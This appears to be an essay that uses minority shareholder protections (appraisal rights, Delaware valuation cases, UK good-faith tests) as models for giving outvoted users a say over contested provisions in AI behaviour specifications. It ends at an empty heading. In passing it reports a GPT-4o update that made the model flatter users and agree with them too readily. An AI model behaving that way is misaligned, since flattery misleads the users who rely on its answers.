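# Minority Shareholder Protections as Models for Governing Contested AI Values

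## Who decides how a model behaves, and who is outvoted

Minority shareholder protections are company-law rules that limit what a majority of owners, or one dominant owner, can do to the other owners. Some let the smaller owners block a change, while others allow the change but make somebody pay for it. Courts and legislatures have built up these rules over almost two centuries because investors in a company are bound even by decisions they voted against.

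Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have created a similar problem. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic writes one document on how its model should behave, and the model answers millions of people who disagree about religion, politics and the ethics of killing animals. Most of these people have no say in the document. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the lack of public input into such documents and lists shareholders' information and control rights among the legal structures that people working on AI might adapt.

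### What a behavior specification is

A behavior specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave, which the developer uses in training and evaluation. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec. Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026, and Microsoft published a rulebook that September. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents with little independent guidance on how to write them. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution but speaks only for himself, thinks nothing should depend on the word "constitution" and suggests that the text may work more as a guide to raising the model than as a law for it to follow.

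The text shapes the model mostly through training; the model does not execute it clause by clause like a program. In outline, the developer gathers prompts that touch on a provision, the model produces answers, and human graders or another AI model score those answers against the text. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some systems also retrieve the specification and reason about it before they answer, as Kolt and colleagues note. A developer can also give the model the text as a standing instruction, but Carlsmith considers its use in creating and grading training data more important.

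Winning a change to the text therefore does not guarantee a change in behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that the company's models do not fully match the Model Spec and explains why: training lags behind new wording, it sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, it cannot cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training may do so for reasons that fail elsewhere. *SpecEval* (2025) cites OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, although the Model Spec discouraged such sycophancy. The text may also not cover every model. Carlsmith says that Claude's constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline production models but not necessarily to models for research or other special purposes.

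### What the current texts contain

OpenAI issued its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company rebuilt the text on five values: doing what people actually intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and open, respecting people's agency, and showing care. Hardly anyone objects to the list, but people disagree when the values conflict. The Spec handles these conflicts mainly through a chain of command, a ranking of whose instructions prevail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new and old texts and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

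A provision's rank in that chain matters a great deal to anyone who dislikes it. Hard rules bind everybody, and neither users nor developers who build applications on the model can switch them off. They are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping with catastrophic weapons. Defaults rank below them, and users can override some, including truthfulness and objectivity, only by explicit instruction. Others, such as tone, can change in response to hints from the context. A user who loses the argument over a default can therefore still override it in their own conversations.

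Some provisions are contested in the strict sense that informed people disagree about them because their values differ, and more facts would not settle the matter. OpenAI writes that models often operate where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, and the answer marked as a violation dwells on the need to justify such a company ethically. Plenty of thoughtful people would prefer the second answer.

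The October 2026 text has other contested clauses. By default the model approaches questions objectively, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) it should take a particular perspective only when somebody explicitly asks for one, not because it guesses the user would like it. But people who disagree about a moral question also tend to disagree about what counts as treating it objectively. Another passage, which Mowshowitz reproduces, warns against a model that privately decides what a person really wants or "what future society should choose". The model may point out consequences and invite second thoughts, but the human then decides. People who put individual choice first will welcome that clause, unlike those who think a capable system should refuse to serve a cruel but lawful plan.

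Claude's constitution handles political disagreement in a broadly similar way, with balanced information by default and no unsolicited political opinions, but its general method is different. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. This difference matters for minority rights because a right to challenge a provision is easier to use when the provision settles identifiable cases. If a dissenter objects to a model's character, it is hard to say what they would vote on.

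### Who writes the text, and who has a vote

OpenAI writes the Model Spec, and Anthropic's staff wrote Claude's constitution. According to OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and a broad set of staff from different departments approves the final version. It also says that real consensus is often possible once people write the tradeoffs down precisely. That may well be true inside one firm, whose employees chose to work there, but it is weaker evidence that people outside the firm would agree.

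At least three groups can find themselves on the losing side of a provision:

- **Users.** They can give feedback, reset the defaults and move to a competitor. They have no vote on the text. With the October 2026 release OpenAI asked the public where it disagrees with the balance struck, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports, and developers have run larger consultations since 2023, but in all of this the company keeps the decision.
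- **People who never use the model but feel its effects.** A job applicant may face an employer who screens letters with it; a religious community may find that its neighbors learn about its beliefs from it. These people cannot reset a default or cancel a subscription, and they have no vote either.
- **Investors and staff of the developer.** Investors may vote on who sits on the board, which is some distance from voting on a clause about tobacco. OpenAI's description of its process gives them no role. Staff come closest to having a vote, since some of them approve the text, but an employee outside that circle can only propose and comment.

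So the only people with a formal say are those to whom the developer has given one, and the developer can take it back.

A legislature could in principle step in on behalf of everyone else. In the United States, however, McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the content of these documents runs into the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. They were writing at a time of growing federal interest in the values that models express, including a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in government and later procurement rules on unbiased AI.

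The argument for First Amendment protection is that a specification records what a group of people want expressed on disputed questions, so a law dictating its contents would dictate a viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of other people's posts as expression and held that a state may not interfere with it to get a better ideological balance. But it is far from settled whether a model's output is anyone's speech. Justice Barrett, concurring in *Moody*, questioned whether protection extends to choices a company has handed over to an AI system. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, that a chatbot's output was speech. A detailed specification probably helps the developer because it shows people making the choices. The government has more freedom as a customer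 than as a lawmaker, since it can decide what to buy for its own use.

A developer can still bind itself by writing rights for outsiders into its own charter or contracts. Doing so raises no question of government censorship, and company law has a long record of such rights.

### How a company divides power

A company pools money from many people and gives each of them shares in return. An ordinary share carries a claim on part of the profits and, usually, one vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which makes the large decisions and appoints managers to run the business from day to day. The charter, a founding document, sets out the kinds of shares and the powers each carries, and shareholders can normally amend it by vote.

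With 100 shares and simple majority voting, whoever holds 51 can fill every seat on the board. Often fewer are enough. If the owners of 30 shares don't vote, 36 of the remaining 70 will decide the election. A special class of shares with greater voting power can have the same effect, and some AI developers use special classes. Lawyers therefore use the term "controller" for a person or group with enough votes or power to decide for the enterprise, whether or not it is a numerical majority. In company law, the minority is all the other shareholders. More generally, a minority is anyone who is bound by a collective decision but lacks the power to determine it. By this definition, the developer is the controller of a behavior specification, and its users are a minority even though they outnumber its staff by many thousands to one.

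Shareholders accept being outvoted because requiring everyone to agree would be worse for nearly everybody. Suppose a company with 100 shares can move its factory and so raise the value of each share from $10 to $12, a gain of $200 in all. If every owner had to agree, the owner of a single share could refuse until the others paid as much as the $198 they stand to gain. Several owners might try this at once, and the move would never happen. Majority rule removes this problem and lets the company respond to events that nobody foresaw when they bought in.

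The same rule lets a controlling shareholder profit at the minority's expense. Suppose a controller owns 60 of a company's 100 shares and has the company buy supplies at an inflated price from another firm that the controller owns outright. The company loses $100, and the other firm makes a $70 profit. The controller bears $60 of the loss as a shareholder and comes out $10 ahead, while the remaining shareholders lose $40. In general, a controller with a fraction *a* of the shares profits from any deal that costs the company *C* and gives the controller a private benefit *B* greater than *aC*. If *B* is also smaller than *C*, the deal destroys wealth, but the controller still has a reason to do it. The smaller the controller's stake, the wider the range of such deals.

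In other cases, a majority may sincerely believe that the factory should move and take nothing on the side, yet still leave the minority with a business it never wanted. Most disputes over contested provisions look like this. But OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the goals in its Model Spec of 27 October 2025. A provision that avoids controversy can serve the developer's private interest at the expense of people who wanted a franker answer, which is closer to the case of the inflated supplies.

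### Veto protection and compensation protection

The law can protect a minority in two basic ways. It can forbid a change without the minority's consent (veto protection), or allow the change and require payment for the loss (compensation protection). Lawyers call the first a property rule and the second a liability rule, terms that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced in a 1972 *Harvard Law Review* article.

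With a veto, the dissenting shareholder sets the price of a change, while with a right to compensation, a court does. Suppose a shareholder believes that the shares are worth $14 each if the factory stays where it is, and a court would value them at $11. With a veto, the majority has to offer at least $14 or give up the move. With a right to compensation, the move goes ahead and the shareholder gets $11. A veto protects the shareholder's own valuation, including reasons that no court would recognize, but it brings back the holdout problem, because a shareholder who privately thinks $11 is fair can insist on $20. Compensation prevents holdouts, but the dissenter bears the risk that the court sets the wrong price. It also assumes that money can measure the loss, which is reasonable for shares. A person who thinks that a model's default answer misleads millions of strangers on a moral question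 has a complaint, but there is no obvious sum that would compensate them.

### An invented example: 100 people and 10 wordings

In this hypothetical example, a developer asks a panel of 100 people to choose the default answer its model will give when a user asks whether it is wrong to kill animals for food. The 10 candidate wordings range gradually from wording 1, which states that it is not wrong, to wording 10, which states that it is, with the most even-handed in the middle. The panel divides into blocs whose members agree with one another.

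| Bloc | First choice | Order of preference | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | Wording 1 | Lower numbers over higher | Wording 10 |
| 25 people | Wording 10 | Higher numbers over lower | Wording 1 |
| 15 people | Wording 5 | The nearer to 5, the better | Wording 10 |

Under majority rule, wording 1 beats every alternative by at least 60 votes to 40. The bloc of 60 is the controller, so it doesn't need to bargain, and the bloc of 25 ends up with the wording it likes least. If the developer then puts 20 more questions to the panel and the blocs hold together, the bloc of 60 will win every vote.

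Whether this outcome is bad depends on how much people care. If each step between a person's first choice and the adopted wording counts as one unit of loss, wording 1 means a loss of nine units for each person in the bloc of 25 and four for each person in the bloc of 15, or 285 in total. Wording 5 would bring the total to 365, and no other wording has a lower total than wording 1, so the majority has chosen well by this measure. But if each of the 40 outvoted people minds every step twice as much as a majority member does, the total is 570 for wording 1 and only 490 for wording 5. Wording 5 has the lower total of the two once the outvoted people mind each step more than one and a half times as much as the majority does. A ballot with one vote per person doesn't measure how much each person cares, and panel members who want more weight have an incentive to exaggerate.

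## Leaving with payment: appraisal rights since the nineteenth century

For much of the nineteenth century, an American company generally could not merge into another without the consent of every shareholder, because courts treated its charter as a contract among the state and all the shareholders (Carney and Sharfman 2023, *The Exit Theory of Judicial Appraisal*). An investor in one railroad had not agreed to own part of a different one. The law professor Bayless Manning later illustrated this objection by asking how a man who owned a horse could suddenly find that he owned a cow.

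The rule gave every shareholder a veto, which let them hold out for a bribe. According to *Shareholder Appraisal Rights* (2022), a single holder could block even highly valuable deals. Founders could have avoided this by writing majority rule and a right to leave into their charters, but apparently they didn't.

### From unanimity to majority rule

A Pennsylvania court got around the veto in 1858, in *Lauman v. Lebanon Valley Railroad Company*. The Philadelphia and Reading Railroad controlled the smaller Lebanon Valley line, which was still under construction, and agreed to absorb it. Lauman, a Lebanon Valley shareholder, objected. The court accepted that he could not be forced to join a new company. But it compared the merger to selling a company's assets and winding it up, which did not require unanimity, and to dividing land among joint owners. Lauman was therefore entitled to the value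 of his share, and the court blocked the merger only until the company gave security for that payment, at double the market value of his stock.

Legislatures then made majority approval the general rule, and statutes giving dissenters a buyout gradually became the norm. In *Voeller v. Neilston Warehouse Co.* (1941), an Ohio dispute that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, two-thirds of the shareholders had approved a sale of nearly all the company's assets. The sale went ahead, and the dissenters wrote to the company with the value they put on their stock, which the company refused to pay. The case shows how far the dissenter's position had changed, since the sale was settled and the parties were arguing only about money. All American states now have such a statute (Matthews 2020, *The Market Exception in Appraisal Statutes*).

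Scholars still disagree about what the payment is for. Carney and Sharfman think its purpose was always to provide an exit where the market offered none. In 1840 the New York Stock Exchange listed 112 stocks, and on an average day investors traded about 38 shares of each. Lauman probably had no way to sell. On this view, a shareholder who can sell on a liquid market does not need appraisal. The rival view is that appraisal also protects against a bad price, and *Lauman* gives it some support, because the buyer there already controlled the company it was buying. A market offers little protection in that situation, because once investors learn that a controller is about to underpay the minority, the share price falls to match, and a shareholder who sells takes the loss anyway.

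### How an appraisal works in Delaware

Delaware is the most important state for American company law, and its courts handle almost all appraisal cases about public companies. Section 262 of the Delaware Code sets out the procedure:

1. The company proposes a merger or one of a few similar changes, such as converting into another type of entity. Amending the charter or selling all the assets does not trigger appraisal unless the charter says so.
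2. At least 20 days before the shareholders' meeting, the company tells them that they have appraisal rights.
3. A dissenter sends the company a written demand before the vote. Voting against the merger does not count as a demand, and voting for it forfeits the right.
4. The dissenter keeps the shares until the merger takes effect, and from then on has no vote and receives no new dividends. For 60 days, a dissenter who has not gone to court can change course and accept the deal.
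5. Within 120 days of the merger, a dissenter or the company asks the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to value the shares. If the shares traded on an exchange, the court normally dismisses the case unless the claimants together hold more than 1% of the class or the deal price of their shares exceeds $1 million.
6. A judge sets the fair value, and the company pays it with interest at five percentage points over the Federal Reserve's discount rate.

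A shareholder who forgets the letter in step 3 gets the deal price like everybody else.

Traded shares are also an exception. Holders of stock that is listed on an exchange or has more than 2,000 holders of record have no appraisal right if the merger gives them other widely traded stock, since they can sell it. They get the right back if they must accept cash. This is odd on the exit theory, because a shareholder who receives cash has already left. Carney and Sharfman blame the local lawyers who earn fees from valuation disputes. *Shareholder Appraisal Rights* instead criticizes the exception for protecting dissenters too little. It prefers the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state laws that protects them better, and argues that procedural hurdles make suing directors for breach of duty a poor substitute for appraisal.

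Shareholders might also waive their appraisal rights. Fisch (2022) thinks both public and private companies should be able to adopt such waivers, though she finds their validity under current law questionable at best.

### What the Aruba shares were worth

Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought Aruba Networks, a public company, in 2015 for $24.67 a share. Aruba had approached five other likely buyers, and none was interested. Two Verition funds refused the price and asked for appraisal. By the time of the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Verition Partners Master Fund Ltd. v. Aruba Networks, Inc.* (2019), the parties and the judges had produced several different values for the shares.

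| Value per share | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| $32.57 | Verition's claim |
| $24.67 | The price HP paid |
| $19.75 | Aruba's position after the trial |
| $19.10 | The deal price minus synergies, by Aruba's estimate |
| $18.20 | The deal price minus synergies, by the trial judge's estimate |
| $17.13 | The average market price in the 30 days before news of the deal leaked |

Synergies are the extra profits that a buyer expects from combining two businesses, for instance by cutting duplicate jobs. The deal price usually includes part of these gains. Delaware's statute excludes any value that arises from the merger, so a court that starts from the deal price has to subtract that part. The dissenter is entitled to a proportionate share of what the company was worth on its own.

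The trial judge chose the old market price, $17.13. He had first worked out $18.20 by subtracting the sellers' share of HP's expected synergies from the deal price. He assumed that Aruba's shareholders had received 31% of the synergies, the average in a study in which sellers' shares ranged from 6% to 51%. A share of 6% would have given about $23, and 51% about $14. He thought even $18.20 was too high because it still included a gain from putting the company under a single owner, who can watch managers more closely than scattered shareholders can. He had no estimate of that gain, so he used the market price instead.

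The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him and awarded $19.10. Neither side had offered evidence of any such extra gain, and HP's estimate of synergies probably already covered whatever savings it expected from better management. The judge's theory also did not fit the facts, because HP was itself a public company and the merger replaced one scattered group of shareholders with another.

Shareholders who accepted HP's deal received $24.67 per share. Verition sought appraisal instead and, almost four years after the merger closed, was awarded $19.10 per share before interest, $5.57 less than HP had been willing to pay.

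Whether that is fair depends on what a shareholder owns. Korsmo and Myers (2022) write that Delaware has long entitled shareholders to a portion of what the whole firm would be worth to a single owner, which can be more than the market price of their shares. *Appraisal Rights and "Fair Value"* proposes deleting the statute's exclusion of merger gains. According to the paper, judges have often failed to apply the exclusion anyway, partly because they are trained in law and the merger price gives them a definite number to rely on. They also worry that a majority could exploit the minority more easily if courts used the price from before the merger was announced.

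### Who uses appraisal, and what they earn

Shareholders filed only 266 appraisal cases in the Court of Chancery between 1977 and 1997. Investment funds then began buying shares after a company announced a merger, withholding their votes, and demanding appraisal in the hope that a judge would value the shares above the deal price. The main study of this practice, known as appraisal arbitrage, is *The Long Rise and Quick Fall of Appraisal Arbitrage* (Jiang, Li and Thomas, 2021). It examines 545 Delaware deals from January 2015 to June 2019 in which shareholders could have sought appraisal, finds that they did so in 122, and compares the results with an earlier sample covering 2000 to 2014.

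At the peak, from 2015 to 2017, petitioners challenged about a quarter of eligible deals. Hedge funds accounted for 86% of the money at stake from 2015 to 2019, and individual investors for 0.5%. The median stake was $16.8 million. Settled cases took 406 days on average, and cases that a court decided took 2.6 years. A long wait was not necessarily bad for a fund, because interest over 2.6 years would add about 20% to the award if the discount rate were 2%.

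The average gross return per deal then fell from 98.2% in 2000–2014 to 13.2% in 2015–2019. In cases that went to trial, judges set fair value an average of 50.6% above the deal price in the earlier period and 5.3% below it in the later one, when interest alone brought in 18.1%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to two Delaware Supreme Court decisions of 2017, *DFC Global* and *Dell*, which told the lower court to give more weight to the price from an open sale. The judges' preference for a real price is understandable, since the two sides in *Dell* had used the same forecasting technique and arrived at values $28 billion apart. Their explanation is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effects of these decisions from those of a 2016 law that shut out most small claims and let companies reduce the interest by paying early.

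The funds may have protected more than their own interests, since they tended to challenge suspicious deals. Buyers in the challenged deals had initially offered an average of 26.5% more than the earlier share price, compared with 51.2% in the unchallenged ones. Deals that forced out a minority made up 12.3% of the challenged group and 3.3% of the rest, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other features of the deals. Korsmo and Myers (2016) defend the trade in such shares as beneficial and find little substance in the objection that it threatens deals or enriches dissenters at other shareholders' expense.

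Other shareholders would benefit mostly from deals that nobody litigates. Boone, Broughman and Macias (2017) describe how appraisal can work like a reserve price at an auction, since a bidder who fears a higher award has a reason to offer everybody more. That threat disappears if the court just awards the merger price. Choi and Talley (2017) show in a formal model that such a rule is equivalent to having no appraisal, and that it tends to lower the prices buyers pay. But if courts give the deal price no weight, shareholders in any merger can bet on which expert the judge will believe.

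### The protests over GPT-4o

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a declining organization by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and trying to change it, which he called voice. Appraisal pays dissenting shareholders to exit, but they lose their vote and with it their voice. An AI company's users have no vote to lose and can cancel at any time without going to court, but they are limited in what they can take with them.

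OpenAI came close to testing this with GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests under #Keep4o began within hours, and OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The dispute was about a whole model rather than a clause in a behavior specification, but many complaints were about how the replacement behaved.

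Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post, developed ten categories and applied them with high agreement. About 13% of the posts described dependence on the model for work, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion or something similar. Almost 59% fitted none of the categories. One user complained that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to a creative business, and others said the main issue was the right to choose a model, whatever the merits of GPT-5.

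Lai also used a computer to score the posts for language about lost choice and about rights. Lai considers the forced removal a key catalyst that turned private grievances into a collective protest. The data can support an association between the two kinds of language, but they give little support to the causal claim. The posts came from 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each.

In a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them by theme, reason and demand. People wrote about relationships built over long use, whether the replacement was adequate, and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Wu concludes that a technically newer version is not necessarily a replacement from the user's side. Neither study can show how many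 of ChatGPT's users minded, since people who didn't mind had no reason to use the hashtag.

The protesters won the model's return in August 2025 through voice, but they had no right to it, so OpenAI could take it away again six months later. A right to keep an old model would sometimes preserve its faults, though, and there was a serious argument for removing GPT-4o. An update to it had already produced the sycophancy described earlier, and OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements.

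### Old versions, copies and settings

Continued access to an old version would come closest to letting Lauman keep his horse. Developers already offer some such access through the API, the channel that lets other software call a model. OpenAI kept a fixed copy of GPT-4o from November 2024 available there. But according to Wu, the later version that ChatGPT users had grown used to was available only under a label that moved with each update, and OpenAI removed it in February 2026 without publishing a fixed copy.

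Someone who leaves gets more if the model is open-weight. Its developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anybody with suitable hardware can run or retrain a copy that the developer cannot later recall. Copying a model takes nothing from those who stay, whereas dividing up property, which the *Lauman* court had to consider, leaves them with less. The person leaving has to pay for the computing, though, and gets the original developer's later improvements only if it publishes those too.

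Settings offer a smaller form of exit by letting users opt out of one provision at a time. In the 100-person example, the developer could keep wording 1 as the default and let each of the 15 choose wording 5 for their own conversations. This avoids the holdout problem, because nobody's choice blocks anybody else's. But users can't opt out of hard rules this way, and a setting works only as long as the developer honors it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected.

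### What switching does to the models

Most dissatisfied users will try a competitor, and there is evidence that politics already influences which one. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which people chose an AI system to consult. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when the experimenters paid them for accurate answers. Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

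The researchers then tested what happens when each model learns from its own audience. They trained one copy of each open-weight model on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and another on feedback that was 90% Republican, both based on real survey answers. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies of a small Qwen model gave different answers 41% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. In all five runs for each model, the copies moved apart in the expected political direction.

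These percentages are not a forecast. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, and a gentler training method produced differences of only 3% to 4% in the two models tested. Some of the disagreement may also be random, since the researchers did not train pairs of models on the same mix of feedback for comparison. When they pooled both parties' feedback in a test on one small model, disagreement fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. A developer can therefore choose to limit the effect.

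Still, the experiment suggests that exit can do a harm that Lauman's departure did not. When people leave a model, it loses their feedback and learns from a narrower audience. Dissenters who can't leave, perhaps because an employer chose the model, lose allies. In the example, if the bloc of 15 leaves the panel, the bloc of 60 goes from 60% of the votes to 71%, and the bloc of 25 faces it alone.

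Settings can separate users in a similar way within one model. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback that identified each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of the test questions, while the small Qwen model did so for only 3–4%. Users of such a model may therefore get different answers without anyone having to leave it.

### Can competition stand in for a right to leave?

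There is a more hopeful theory, in which a user does well because several developers compete for them, even though none of the developers shares the user's aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, set out the condition for this. A utility function assigns a number to how good an outcome is for somebody. Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the user's utility from action *a* when the world is in state *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) for that of developer *i*. The theory needs non-negative weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *c* such that, for every action and state,

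|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small error. In words, some weighted mix of the developers' aims must come close to the user's.

In their example, a doctor consults medical models that each favor one company's drugs. Suppose there are two drugs from different companies, and each company sponsors one model. Each model scores a drug by its benefit to the patient, plus 0.2 if the model's sponsor makes it. The average score for either drug is its benefit plus 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

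Under this condition, Collina and colleagues prove three results about the equilibria of the game among developers, meaning the situations in which no developer gains by changing its model alone:

- If a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to the best action, talking to all the competing models does so too.
- A less strategic user, who reports honestly and tends to choose better actions without always choosing the best, gets close to the same outcome under somewhat weaker assumptions about the information available.
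- A user who tests every model and then picks one also does nearly as well as with an aligned model, with no further assumptions about that information.

The last result is the closest to switching. If every model served the user badly, at least one developer would be better off offering what an aligned model would offer, and would win the user by doing so.

To check whether the condition is realistic, the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios as a stand-in for a person, then made up to 100 imperfect copies of it by rewording its instructions. The best mix of the copies matched the original better than any single copy did. They found the same pattern when they compared people's survey answers with those of language models. These results suggest that the condition is realistic, but the theory also assumes that users can work out how well each model will serve them.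 It is hard to see how someone would do that for a moral question on which they want advice.

The condition also favors some minorities over others. Suppose two developers compete over the panel's question about killing animals for food, one with the preferences of the bloc of 60 and the other with those of the bloc of 25. If each step away from a first choice reduces satisfaction by the same amount, satisfaction under any mix of the two sets of preferences changes in a straight line from wording 1 to wording 10. The bloc of 15 is most satisfied at wording 5, so even the best-fitting mix differs from its preferences by more than two steps at some wording. But if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, a mix with weights of five-ninths and four-ninths matches the bloc of 15 exactly. The guarantee that competition between two extremes will serve people in the middle can therefore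 depend on how quickly their dissatisfaction grows, which nobody measures.

### A price for the bloc of 15

Appraisal would go further than competition by paying the dissenters. Suppose wording 5 was the default and the majority votes to replace it with wording 1. The 15 members of the bloc refuse to vote for the change, demand payment and leave. By analogy with Delaware law, the developer would pay them for what they lost relative to the old default, which is four steps each. If a step is worth $10 to each member, the developer would owe the bloc $600.

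Each member of the bloc of 25 also loses four steps, for a total of $1,000, and the bloc of 60 gains $2,400. The majority could pay both losing groups in full and still gain. But if the outvoted members mind each step twice as much, the cost rises to $3,200, and a majority that had to pay it would keep wording 5. A duty to pay would make the majority take account of how strongly the others feel.

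The trouble is the $10. The judges in *Aruba* had a market price, a negotiated deal and several forecasts, and the figures before them still ran from $17.13 to $32.57. For a default answer there are at least four candidates for fair value, and they measure different things:

- **A refund of the subscription.** This is easy to calculate and resembles the trading price of a share. It ignores whatever the user valued above the fee, and it gives nothing to people who use the model for free.
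- **The cost of moving to another model.** A business could show the hours it spent rebuilding its prompts and routines. This would suit the work complaints in Lai's study and do little for someone who had lost a companion, or who objects to the new answer on principle.
- **The sum the user would accept.** This comes closest to the actual loss, but users who expect payment will exaggerate. Some will refuse any amount, and a person who thinks killing animals is wrong may well regard the offer as a bribe.
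- **The old behavior itself.** Restored access or a working setting avoids the need for a price, so long as the complaint concerns the person's own conversations.

Delaware's appraisal cases also depend on funds that can buy up shares until a lawsuit is worth the expense. A fund cannot buy users' moral disagreements, so nobody would bring claims of $40 per person without a cheap collective procedure.

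I think only the fourth of these options is worth building for contested provisions. The baseline matters for it too, because if a model has never given an answer the dissenter liked, there is no old behavior to restore.

### People affected through someone else's use

A shareholder who takes the money has no further stake in the company, however much its business changes. But a dissenter who stops using an AI model still lives among the people who use it. If one of the 15 objects that wording 1 will mislead millions of strangers, switching to another model still leaves those strangers with wording 1.

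A job applicant whose letter an employer screens with the model cannot leave the developer, because the employer holds the account. Competition among developers will tend to give the employer what it wants. The guarantee that Collina and colleagues prove has the same gap. It protects the doctor who consults the models, but protects the patient only so far as the doctor's aims include the patient's good. The applicant could look for a different employer, but several employers may use the same model, and the applicant may never learn which model an employer used.

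## Separate votes and limits on amending a company's constitution, 1900 to 2026

People who cannot escape a decision by leaving need some power over it. Under company law, a court can strike down a change to a company's constitution if the majority misused its power, and some shareholders get a separate vote on changes to the rights of their own shares.

Many companies also require a supermajority, meaning more than a simple majority, for such changes. In Britain, amending the articles of association, the equivalent of an American charter, takes 75% of the votes cast. A supermajority requirement helps a minority only if the minority likes the existing rule. In the 100-person example, the bloc of 60 could not replace wording 5 with wording 1 if the change needed 75 votes. But if wording 1 were already the default, the other 40 people would need to win over 35 members of the majority to change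 it.

### The good-faith test

In 1897, Gold Reefs of West Africa changed its articles to collect a debt from the estate of Emilio Zuccani, a shareholder who had died. Zuccani was the only holder of fully paid shares, having received 27,885 of them as payment for property the company bought. He also held shares that he had not fully paid for, and he died owing £6,072 on them, which his estate could not cover. The articles gave the company a lien, meaning a claim on a member's shares as security for debts, but only over shares that were not fully paid. Five days after Zuccani's death, the company called a meeting to delete that limit and posted the notice to his old address.

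His executors sued, but the Court of Appeal let the company enforce the new lien in *Allen v Gold Reefs of West Africa, Ltd* (1900). Lindley, the senior judge, wrote that a majority must use its power to alter the articles "bona fide [in good faith] for the benefit of the company as a whole". He admitted that a change affecting only one estate looked suspicious. But the new article applied to anyone who held fully paid shares, and he found no bad faith in the directors.

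Judge Vaughan Williams accepted the test but disagreed about the result. The company had bought property with shares that the seller could freely transfer, and in his view it could not later reduce the value of that payment. Lindley answered that Zuccani could have bargained for an exemption but hadn't. A company cannot break its contracts by changing its articles, so a shareholder with a separate promise might well have won.

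A business customer of an AI developer might obtain such a promise, for instance that a default will stay fixed for the length of a contract. An ordinary subscriber is closer to Zuccani's position.

Later courts mostly let the majority judge whether an amendment benefited the company. *Secretarial practice*, an old handbook for company secretaries, cites a 1927 case, *Shuttleworth v Cox Brothers*, for the rule that the company decides what benefits it, unless no reasonable person could agree. The modern test is similar. Mondaq's *Testing the limits* describes a dispute over a clause that lets a majority make the other shareholders join in a sale, and says a valid amendment must be made in good faith and have a benefit that a reasonable person could see.

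*Greenhalgh v Arderne Cinemas* (1951) raised the harder question of whose benefit counts when members' interests conflict. The articles required any member selling shares to offer them to the other members first. Mallard, the majority shareholder, had agreed to sell control to an outsider, so the majority changed the articles to let a member sell to an outsider if a general meeting approved. Greenhalgh objected that only the majority could count on approval.

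Lord Evershed asked whether the change would benefit a hypothetical individual member and whether it unfairly discriminated between the majority and the minority. He upheld the change because it formally gave every member the same right.

The hypothetical member is useful in a company because nearly all members want their shares to be worth more. Users of an AI model share no such aim when a provision is contested. For example, they disagree about whether killing animals is wrong, and whether a typical user benefits from being told that it isn't depends on the answer. A developer could satisfy the good-faith test by sincerely believing that its new wording was better. A change that the developer made to protect itself at users' expense might still fail the test, if somebody could prove the motive.

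### The Australian exception

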